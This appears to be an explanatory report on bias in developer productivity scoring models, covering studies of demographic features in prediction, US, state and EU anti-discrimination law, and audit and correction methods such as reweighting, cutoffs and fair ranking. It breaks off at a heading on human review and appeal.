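The best evidence that a model need not lose accuracy without protected attributes comes from education, although much of the debate assumes that it does. *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness* (Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2024) predicted students' results in four datasets, using demographic features, study records, or both. The demographic features included gender and age, but also region, parents' jobs and the name of the school. The study records included earlier grades, absences and activity on learning websites.

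The table shows the results for their more flexible type of model, which is based on decision trees. The first two rows show typical errors, so lower is better. The last two show F1 scores, which measure correct classification, so higher is better.

| Prediction | Simple guess | Demographic features | Study records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score of 12,411 Colombian engineering students | 23.1 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
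| Final grade in a Portuguese school dataset (1,044 records) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Grade band of 480 pupils, mostly from Kuwait and Jordan | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pass or fail for 22,437 online learners in the UK | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Demographic features sometimes predicted results fairly well by themselves, but they added almost nothing once the model had study records. The models still used them, and in the Portuguese data these features accounted for 26% of total feature importance, although including them made predictions slightly worse.

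For the online learners, Cohausz and colleagues also deleted the demographic terms from a simpler trained model, which changed the prediction for 33% of the students. That figure probably overstates the influence of these features, because they didn't refit the remaining weights, as anyone removing the features in practice would. But a student could still reasonably object if a feature that didn't improve the model determined whether the model predicted she would fail.

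Leaving the features out did little to close gaps between groups in three of the four datasets. The researchers measured each gap by dividing the lowest group's rate of positive predictions (or its average predicted grade) by the highest group's, so that 1 means no gap. For the pupils from Kuwait, Jordan and elsewhere, the average ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.59. In the other three datasets, it rose by at most 0.03. In the Portuguese data, the gap between groups with different travel times to school widened, with the ratio falling from 0.87 to 0.80.

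Cohausz and colleagues explain how removing a demographic feature can make a model's predictions worse. A demographic feature may affect another feature without affecting the result, and a model given the demographic feature can correct for this. The commit example is such a case, since group membership changes how often people commit but not how much they produce. The researchers think such cases are rare, and they advise leaving demographic features out of the model but still collecting them to check its results.

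A test closer to software had a similar result. It used the publication records of 111,156 computer scientists, 15% of them women, to predict each person's h-index five years later. (Someone has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each.) The models explained at least 85% of the variation without gender as an input, and adding it changed neither their overall accuracy nor the differences between men and women. Other features may have carried the same information. Even when gender was left out, women the model predicted would become high performers were about 4% less likely to become one than men with the same prediction.

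These results apply best to a productivity model that has good data on developers' past performance. An h-index can't fall, so today's value determines much of the value in five years, and a pupil's grades in the first two terms are a strong predictor of the third. A model that predicts next year's rating from several earlier ratings would probably gain just as little from sex or age. A model given only commits and lines of code has much less information to predict from, so the attributes might add more.

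Overall accuracy can also change little when predictions for a small group improve a lot. Suppose a group makes up 5% of developers and starts with the same average error as everyone else. If knowing the group halves its error, the overall average error falls by only 2.5%. None of the four student datasets included anything like merge settings or unrecorded mentoring, so they provide little evidence about cases where equally good work leaves different records.

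An employer could run the same comparison on its own developers, fitting the model with and without each attribute and measuring the error separately for each group. Nobody seems to have published such a test for developers' productivity scores. If adding sex made no difference, leaving it out would be an easy decision. If adding it improved the predictions, the features might be missing some of women's work, or the managers might be rating women unfairly. Accuracy would rise in either case, so to tell them apart the employer would need a measure that doesn't depend on the managers' opinions, such as finished projects or a new review of the work by people who don't know who did it.

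## What does the law forbid and require?

In the United States, Ruth's employer can't lawfully decide raises, promotions or layoffs with a model that uses sex as an input, even if including it makes the scores more accurate. The main federal law on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Its central rules are in section 703 (42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2).

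### A score that uses sex or race

Treating someone differently because of a protected attribute is disparate treatment. An employee can prove a violation by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors contributed. If group A in the earlier commit example were men and group B women, the group A developer who got half the score he deserved could cite the separate slopes as evidence. The employer couldn't defend itself by arguing that it needs the accuracy, because section 703 doesn't allow business necessity as a defence against a claim of intentional discrimination.

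Showing that the generalisation is true also doesn't help the employer. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but still ruled against the employer, because many women die younger than the average man.

Recording sex only to compare results between groups is much safer, because it doesn't change anybody's score. Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses sex in training but enters the same value for everyone when scoring, is harder to classify. The best argument that it is lawful is that a man and a woman with the same records get the same score. But a developer who falls below the cutoff could argue that sex helped set the weights, and the text of section 703 doesn't settle the question.

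### A blind score with unequal results

A score that ignores sex can still break the law through disparate impact. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with performance, and both kept out more Black workers than white ones. The Court held that the company could be liable even if it hadn't meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into section 703 in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

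1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would work as well with less impact.

The hypothetical company in the section on fairness flags 20% of men and 40% of women. If it dismisses everyone it flags, 80% of men and 60% of women keep their jobs. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, it usually counts as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 60 / 80 = 0.75, which is below that threshold. The rule is a weak check on smaller layoffs. If the company dismissed 5% of men and 15% of women, women would be three times as likely to lose their jobs, but the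 ratio would be 85 / 95 ≈ 0.89, which passes.

An employee can link the gap to a particular practice when the score comes from Ruth's formula, because anyone with the data can work out what each feature contributes. This might be impossible with a large neural network. In that case, Section 703 lets the court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the employee shows that its parts can't be separated.

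An employer can't excuse a biased score by balancing its final decisions. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let Black employees challenge an exam that had barred them from promotion, even though the state later promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones.

The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) gives the example that an employer might justify a practice by showing that it predicts who will perform well. Most employers would probably cite how accurately their model predicts managers' ratings. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a company defended its employment tests with a study that compared workers' test results with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The study also covered only experienced white workers,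 while the company gave the tests to applicants who were younger, less experienced and often not white. An employee could make both criticisms of a model trained on a narrow group of developers.

Some of the technical corrections from earlier sections matter legally because employees can propose them as alternatives. For example, an employee who lost out because of a total commit count could propose counting commits per week worked instead, which would cost the employer almost nothing.

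Employers who use the score only for pay have an extra argument, because Section 703 allows pay differences under merit systems and systems that base earnings on "quantity or quality of production", as long as the differences don't result from an intention to discriminate. A formula that pays people for finished work fits this description better than a model that predicts a manager's opinion of them.

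### The federal retreat since April 2025

The federal government now does little to enforce the disparate-impact rule. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to eliminate such enforcement and to review their pending cases within 45 days, the trade publication HR Dive reported. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, later directed its staff to close all pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025).

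On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. Under the opinion's reading of Title VII, an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The employee has to allege facts from the start that link the practice to the gap in outcomes between groups. She must also offer an alternative that is equally effective, including on cost.

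The looser standard for employers could decide many disputes over productivity scores. In an earlier example, a model rewarded weekend commits, which were associated with being male but added no information about the work. The employer would struggle to show that this feature is job-related, as the traditional standard requires, but under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard it might be enough to say that people who work at weekends are useful to have.

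That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "business necessity", since many useful things aren't necessary. The opinion also cites *Wards Cove*, a Supreme Court decision of 5 June 1989, for the point about cost. But under section 703, courts should apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The point may still stand, because the opinion cites a 1988 opinion in which four justices said much the same. The opinion's best support comes from rulings in which the Supreme Court narrowed similar kinds of liability in housing and voting law, and the Court may eventually do the same for employment.

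For now, the DOJ opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says it lacks the force of law, and Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that employees can still sue. They must first file a charge with the EEOC. If the agency closes it, they can go to court themselves, but they have to pay for their own lawyers and statisticians. A claim of disparate impact alone can lead to back pay or reinstatement, but not punitive damages.

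The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Withdrawing the guidelines would leave rulings such as *Albemarle* in place.

### Correcting scores by group

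An employer who believes that its model underrates women might add 0.3 points to every woman's score, or give women a lower cutoff. Section 703(l) forbids both for employment tests used in hiring and promotion. Employers may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop "race norming", in which employment offices ranked candidates only against others of the same race.

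Section 703 doesn't define "employment related test", so it is unclear whether a productivity score is one. The model scores developers' ordinary work, not their answers on an exam. Section 703 also mentions ability tests and systems that measure production separately, which suggests that Congress considered them different. But a company that uses a score with a cutoff to choose whom to promote is using it as it would an exam. A prediction of how well someone would perform in a senior role seems closer to a test than a count of last year's finished projects does. An employer who added points to women's scores on the assumption that they aren't test scores would be taking a serious risk.

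The ban probably doesn't apply to ordinary layoffs. It covers the selection of "applicants or candidates for employment or promotion", whereas another part of section 703 mentions discharge. The ban might apply if a company made employees reapply for their own jobs.

This gap hardly helps an employer, because the general ban on disparate treatment still applies. Suppose an employer dismisses men who score below 3.0 and women who score below 2.7. A man who scores 2.9 loses his job, but a woman with the same score doesn't. He can sue, and *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. The employer might defend the lower cutoff as affirmative action, which the Supreme Court allowed in limited forms in 1979 and 1987, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions have undermined those rulings.

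Improving the measure for everyone is much safer, but the timing matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair chance. A company that replaces commit counts with a better measure before scoring anyone is therefore in a stronger position than one that sees the layoff list and adjusts the formula until the list looks balanced.

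An appeals court had already accepted something similar in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). The county chose which parts of a police exam to count partly to reduce the racial gap, then scored every candidate the same way. The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a stricter view, considering even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, an employer could adopt commit size because it measures work better, but not because it helps one group.

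### Age, disability and leave

Title VII doesn't cover age or disability, and the laws covering them allow more correction of scores. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court has held that it covers disparate impact, but employers can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. The Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion. *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) held that the act doesn't forbid favouring older workers over younger ones. Federal age law would therefore let a company raise older developers' scores, though some states also prohibit age discrimination against younger workers.

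The law sometimes requires employers to adjust for an individual's disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that screen out even one person because of a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary for the business. A developer who uses a screen reader can therefore challenge a score without statistics about other screen-reader users, which a small company could not supply. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, but they needn't lower a production standard that applies to everyone.

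EEOC guidance from 2002 gives an example that closely resembles a productivity score. A salesperson takes five months of leave as an accommodation. Her company compares everyone's sales over a full year and automatically dismisses those far below the median, including her. The EEOC considers this unlawful because the company should have assessed her on the months she worked.

The Family and Medical Leave Act leads to the same result for many parents and carers, because its regulations forbid employers to count protected leave against someone in decisions such as promotion or discipline. Dismissing the developer in the earlier example for her score, which fell to 2.7 because of her leave, would probably be illegal, whether or not women as a group scored lower. An employer may, however, refuse a bonus for making 200 commits to someone who missed the target because of protected leave, if it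 treats people on comparable kinds of leave the same way.

### States and cities

Of the places considered here, California has the strictest rules on these scores. Its regulations, announced in the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), have applied since October 2025. They cover both direct discrimination and disparate impact by automated systems, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025). The National Law Review reports that employers must also keep the systems' decision data for at least four years. These records could help an employee find out why she got a low score.

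California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing people solely on the basis of an automated system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) lists managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files as examples. The employee also gets a description of the data the system used and the name of someone who can explain the decision. These rights are useful, but a manager's evaluation is weak corroboration if the model learned from managers' ratings.

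Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the state replaced the act in May before it took effect. The new law drops that duty and mostly requires notices, records and disclosure (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

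The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* may not cover every productivity score. It protects employees as well as applicants, but it covers employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which seems to describe hiring. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* nevertheless advises employers to check the tools they use for promotion, pay and performance management.

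New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist decisions on hiring or promotion. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and the law doesn't apply to scores used only for layoffs. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found weaknesses in the city's enforcement. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

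### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known US lawsuit over AI and employment concerns hiring, not the scoring of employees. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, companies that sell productivity scores may also be held liable for their models.

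In May 2025, Lin provisionally let older applicants join an age-discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. She ruled in June 2026 that claims under California law could also go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported. The plaintiffs now want to bring nationwide class claims over race, sex, age and disability.

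Workday opposed those classes on 10 November 2026 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says applicants report the same rejections from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

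Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from Workday contained no ages. Never recording a protected attribute may help a company avoid some disparate treatment, but it also makes disparate impact much harder to prove for anyone challenging a blind score.

### The European Union

EU discrimination law already applies to productivity scores and treats the three designs much as US law does. Giving women a different formula is direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on accurate statistics, a result similar to *Manhart*. A blind score that disadvantages women is indirect discrimination unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the score is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The law allows correction by group only within narrow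 limits. The court rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but accepted a preference in *Marschall* (1997) because it left room to consider each man's circumstances. Adding 0.3 points to every woman's score does not allow for individual circumstances.

Leaving someone unscored can also be illegal. In *Thibault* (1998), a French employer refused to assess a woman's performance for the year because maternity leave had kept her away too long, so she lost the chance of a merit raise. The Court of Justice held that this was sex discrimination. An employer that excludes people on maternity leave from its scoring could be discriminating in the same way.

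The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply without proof of discrimination. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Lawmakers included these systems because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The act exempts some less risky systems, but not those that profile people. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, profiling includes predicting someone's performance at work, so the exemption is unlikely to cover a productivity score.

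Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, including in relation to the people on whom employers will use it. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. The provider (the company that develops the system) must examine the data for likely biases and take steps to correct them. An employer that builds its own model has the same duties. Article 10 does not require equal numbers of men and women, but a provider that knew only as much about its developers and raters as the published studies report would find it hard to show that its data were representative.

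Checking for bias requires data about protected attributes. Under the GDPR, ethnicity and health, which includes most information about disability, belong to "special categories" that companies may process only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can compare scores by either one under the ordinary data protection rules.

The AI Act lets some companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. As first adopted, the act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, extended it to companies that use such systems and to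 other kinds of AI, but the processing must still be strictly necessary. Employers still can't make people state their ethnicity, so the data may be incomplete.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The GDPR already gives people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an employer whose managers nearly always dismiss the people a model flags.

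## How can bias be found and reduced?

An employer can look for bias by comparing a score's mistakes across groups. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of a developer productivity score by sex, race, age or disability. Vendors mostly report how well their scores match working time.

BlueOptima, the company that criticised the Stanford model, reports a correlation of 0.80 between its own measure and "perfect time tracking". It analyses each code change with 36 metrics and compares it with a benchmark covering more than 750,000 developers. Another vendor, Weave, said on the product-launch site Product Hunt that it estimates how long each pull request would take an expert engineer. The startup directory BetaList lists Weave with a claimed correlation of 0.94.

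A high correlation is compatible with a large bias against a small group. Take a model that is perfect except that it underrates every woman by half a standard deviation. If a tenth of the developers are women and they do equally good work, the correlation between its scores and true output is

1 / √(1 + 0.5² × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.99.

The score proposed in *Fair Developer Score* (2025) has no published results for different groups of developers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues calculate it by grouping commits into tasks, multiplying each developer's effort on a task by the task's importance, and adding up the results. They call the score fair because it gives credit for more than the volume of code. They compared the top tenth of developers by this score with the top tenth by number of commits, pairing people with similar amounts of code and numbers of tasks. In the Linux project, the developers with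 high scores had higher average effort and importance, as expected, because the score is calculated from both. How often people redid or reversed earlier work is a more independent check, and it showed no statistically significant differences in any of five projects. Because the score is a total, taking leave also lowers it.

Jellyfish recommends using engineering data to evaluate individuals to reduce bias, because engineers rarely boast about their own work. This could help a quiet developer whose manager overlooks her, if the data include her work.

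### How an audit works

The auditor first needs a measure of performance that comes from neither the model nor the managers. Experienced developers could judge a random sample of each person's work, including designs and review comments, without knowing whose it is. The auditor must include people the model didn't flag, because the false flag rate is the share of all adequate performers whom the model flagged. Running the model for a few months without acting on its scores also helps, because the company can't see how flagged people would have performed if it has already dismissed them.

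Next, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. Employees' own answers are much better than guesses from names. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of academic peer review, relies on such guesses, so it treats its gender results as exploratory. It also withholds results for very small groups. An employer should do the same, since publishing an average for two people comes close to publishing their scores.

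The auditor can then calculate the false flag rate for each group and check whether the gap could be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of adequate men and 20% of adequate women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

adequate performers in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps need far more people.

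| False flag rates in the two groups | Adequate performers needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |

If 80% of women do adequate work, a company needs 245 women to have 196 who do adequate work, and that is more than many engineering departments employ. Extra men help a little. With four men for every woman, 143 women who do adequate work are enough, but the company still needs about 900 developers.

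A department of 300 developers might have 60 women, 48 of whom do adequate work. If the model wrongly gave low scores to 20% of these 48 women and 10% of the men who do adequate work, an auditor would have only a 37% chance of detecting the gap, and the estimated gap would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the model is fair.

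Comparing scores instead of flags makes bias easier to detect in a small group. If women's scores are 0.3 points too low and scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 112 people per group are enough to detect the gap. Following the same 48 women for four quarters is much less useful than adding new people, because a model that misjudges someone's way of working in one quarter will probably misjudge it in the next. A vendor could get a larger sample by pooling its customers' data, but this creates another problem.

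### How an overall result can hide bias

Among developers whose work is adequate, a model might wrongly flag 25% of women and 15% of men on infrastructure teams, but 5% of women and 15% of men on product teams. If there are as many of these women on infrastructure teams as on product teams, the false flag rate across the company is 15% for both sexes, and a company-wide audit would show no difference between them.

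*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar case, using data on 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and the researchers assume that employers usually rejected the rest.

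Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which is above the four-fifths (80%) threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if a group's rate fell below that threshold and the gap was statistically significant.

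| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| The same, for computing and mathematical jobs only | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 7 of 61 (11.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to positions with adverse impact | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had matched the highest group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

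These counts are corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, the first would be 136 instead of 82. A software company that audits many roles needs a similar correction. With 20 roles and no real bias, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sample size is also a problem again, because the audit needs about 200 women whose work is adequate in each role. For roles with few people, an auditor may learn more from examining individual flags than from a significance test.

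The study doesn't establish why the gaps arose. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may play it differently. She adds that the models learned from the client's current employees, who were probably not very diverse. If so, this may have contributed to the bias.

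The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. So testing a model for fairness during development can't replace testing it on the people it later scores.

Bommasani and colleagues found unequal selection rates, but they couldn't test for unequal error rates because they had no measure of applicants' ability. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and many positions had too few of these applicants to test, so the researchers expect that they missed some adverse impact. An employer auditing its own developers can also test for unequal error rates, because it can look at their work.

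The researchers also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Similarly, a developer who changes jobs could be misjudged in the same way again if her new employer uses the same scoring model.

Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the algorithm and see how they do. She also told the trade publication Human Resources Director that the hiring firm, not the vendor, bears the legal exposure (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). An employer who buys a productivity score therefore has good reason to ask for results by role.

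### Changing the training data

If an audit finds that the model underrates a group because its training data includes too few of that group's members, the obvious fix is to collect more examples from them. More examples won't capture work that leaves no record, and new ratings from the same managers will contain the same bias.

Reweighting is cheaper, because it uses the examples the employer already has. One common version makes low ratings equally frequent in every group. In the invented company where managers rated 200 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women as low performers, 30% of all developers have a low rating. The method divides this 30% by each group's own share:

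weight of a low-rated man = 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and

weight of a low-rated woman = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Reweighting gives low and adequate ratings different weights for men and women, so that the model learns from data in which 30% of each sex are low performers. This removes the average difference in ratings between men and women. But if managers wrongly gave 200 women low ratings, reweighting can't identify those women, and it makes low performance look more common among men than it is. If the ratings were correct, reweighting introduces an error.

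Better labels deal with the bias directly. The employer could have reviewers who don't know the authors rate the work of 100 men and 100 women again. Suppose the managers' ratings match the reviewers' on average for men but are 0.3 points lower for women, and the differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The margin of error is then about 0.22, so the penalty is probably real but could range from 0.08 to 0.52 points. Training a new model on the reviewers' ratings is safer than adding 0.3 points to every woman's score, which would also raise the legal problems of correcting scores by group.

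Even when names are hidden, a reviewer may recognise a colleague's style or know who works on the billing system. Similarly, Janzen and colleagues point out that removing explicit gender labels from a language model's prompt leaves gendered habits of writing in place. They recommend auditing both how the language model judges code and the code it helps people write.

### Changing what the model measures

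In the earlier example, commit size was a better feature, and it corrected the scores without using developers' group membership. BlueOptima's measure of billable effort spreads a large commit over the preceding working days if the developer was present but had committed nothing. This should help people who save up their work, as group B did.

Some work, such as mentoring, will still be missing from the data. A company can ask people to log their mentoring, but some will log every five-minute chat and others will forget. If the log affects pay, people also have a reason to hold pointless meetings.

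Excluding leave is one of the easiest corrections, and some vendors already do it for some measures. Span, an engineering analytics vendor, excludes out-of-office days from its weekly average for focus time and its count of days on which people used AI. An average that excludes leave covers fewer weeks, so it is noisier.

The employer could instead use the last 26 weeks that each person *worked*, however long ago they were. But a developer back from a year's leave would then be scored on weeks from before her team adopted AI agents, when everyone made fewer commits. Comparing her work in each week with her colleagues' work in the same week would largely fix this.

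### Changing the cutoff or the ranking

An employer can lower the cutoff for everyone, which reduces wrong flags in every group but may not make the risk of a wrong flag more equal between groups. Suppose adequate men score 3.5 on average and adequate women 3.3, with scores in each group normally distributed and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Cutoff | Adequate men flagged | Adequate women flagged | Women's risk relative to men's |
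|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 15.9% | 27.4% | 1.7 times |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 2.4 times |

The lower cutoff spares most of the women who would have been wrongly flagged, and the gap between women's and men's rates of wrongful flagging falls from about 12 percentage points to 3. But an adequate woman's risk of being flagged rises relative to an adequate man's. The model also misses more low performers of both sexes. This seems a good trade for layoffs, although the scores and any ranking that uses them remain biased.

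Another option is to reorder the ranking so that it includes each group in proportion. *A First Look at Fairness of Machine Learning Based Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Mohajer, Belle and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two systems that recommend reviewers for code changes. These recommendations can affect productivity scores because a developer who gets fewer requests completes fewer reviews.

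RevFinder and CORMS both learn mainly from who reviewed similar files in the past. The researchers started with 34 open-source projects and kept the four in which they could identify the gender of at least 90% of reviewers and found more than one woman. They compared the gap between men's and women's shares of the suggestions with the gap between their shares of the reviewers. The table shows the difference between the two gaps, averaged over both systems and lists of four, six and ten names.

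| Project | Women | Men | Excess gap, in percentage points | Women that a proportional list of four must include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSSW | 9 | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| GetSentry | 6 | 64 | 3 | 0 |
| Node.js | 5 | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Shopify | 17 | 148 | 8 | 0 |

The average excess is 7.25 percentage points, which the researchers describe as men getting 7.25% more recommendations. In Node.js, however, RevFinder suggested women slightly more often than their share. The researchers attribute the excess to the shortage of women and the popularity of certain male reviewers, but it was largest in BSSW, which had equal numbers of men and women. Each project also had so few women that one very active reviewer could change the result.

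The last column explains much of what happened when the researchers applied a correction developed at LinkedIn. It requires a list of K people to include at least

⌊p × K⌋

women, where p is women's share of the reviewers and the brackets mean rounding down. In BSSW this is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the correction removed the gap completely. In GetSentry it is 0.086 × 4 ≈ 0.34, which rounds down to zero, so a list of four men satisfies the rule. A variant of the method made matters worse there, producing lists of four with no women at all.

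Mohajer and colleagues then tried their own method, which swaps people in and out of the list until the gap is small enough. It brought women into the lists for GetSentry but overrepresented them, with women's share in CORMS's lists of four reaching about three times their share of the reviewers. In BSSW, CORMS's lists of four had started out balanced, but the method unbalanced them and cut accuracy from 79% to 53%. A later version of the study, *Fairness Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Code Reviewer Recommendation*, omits this method.

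The accuracy figures can also reflect bias, because a list of suggested reviewers counts as correct if it includes somebody who actually reviewed the change. If developers tended to ask men, a system that suggests equally qualified women will seem less accurate.

*Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system in which several cooperating language-model agents recommend reviewers, using the candidates' inferred gender and race or ethnicity. The paper reports better accuracy and fairness than earlier methods on four large open-source projects. An employer who copied this system would be assigning work partly by sex and race, which carries legal risks, and would sometimes infer them incorrectly.

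### Scoring teams instead of individuals

A team score avoids ranking individuals and counts some work that individual scores miss. If Ruth spends a morning helping a new colleague on her team, his faster progress raises the team's score. A team score also reduces the effect of bias against one person. If the only woman on a team of eight is scored 0.3 points too low, the team's average falls by about 0.04.

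Differences between teams can still bias team scores. Squash-merging is often a team setting, so it would lower the score of Ruth's whole team, and a team that maintains old systems could score badly every quarter. If older developers are concentrated in that team and the company uses team scores to decide where to cut jobs, they would still be more likely to lose their jobs. Team scores also leave out help given to other teams. They seem best suited to finding problems such as slow builds or long waits for review. An employer can't use them to decide whom to promote, so managers would have to make that decision some other way, and their own biases could affect it.

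### Human review and appeal

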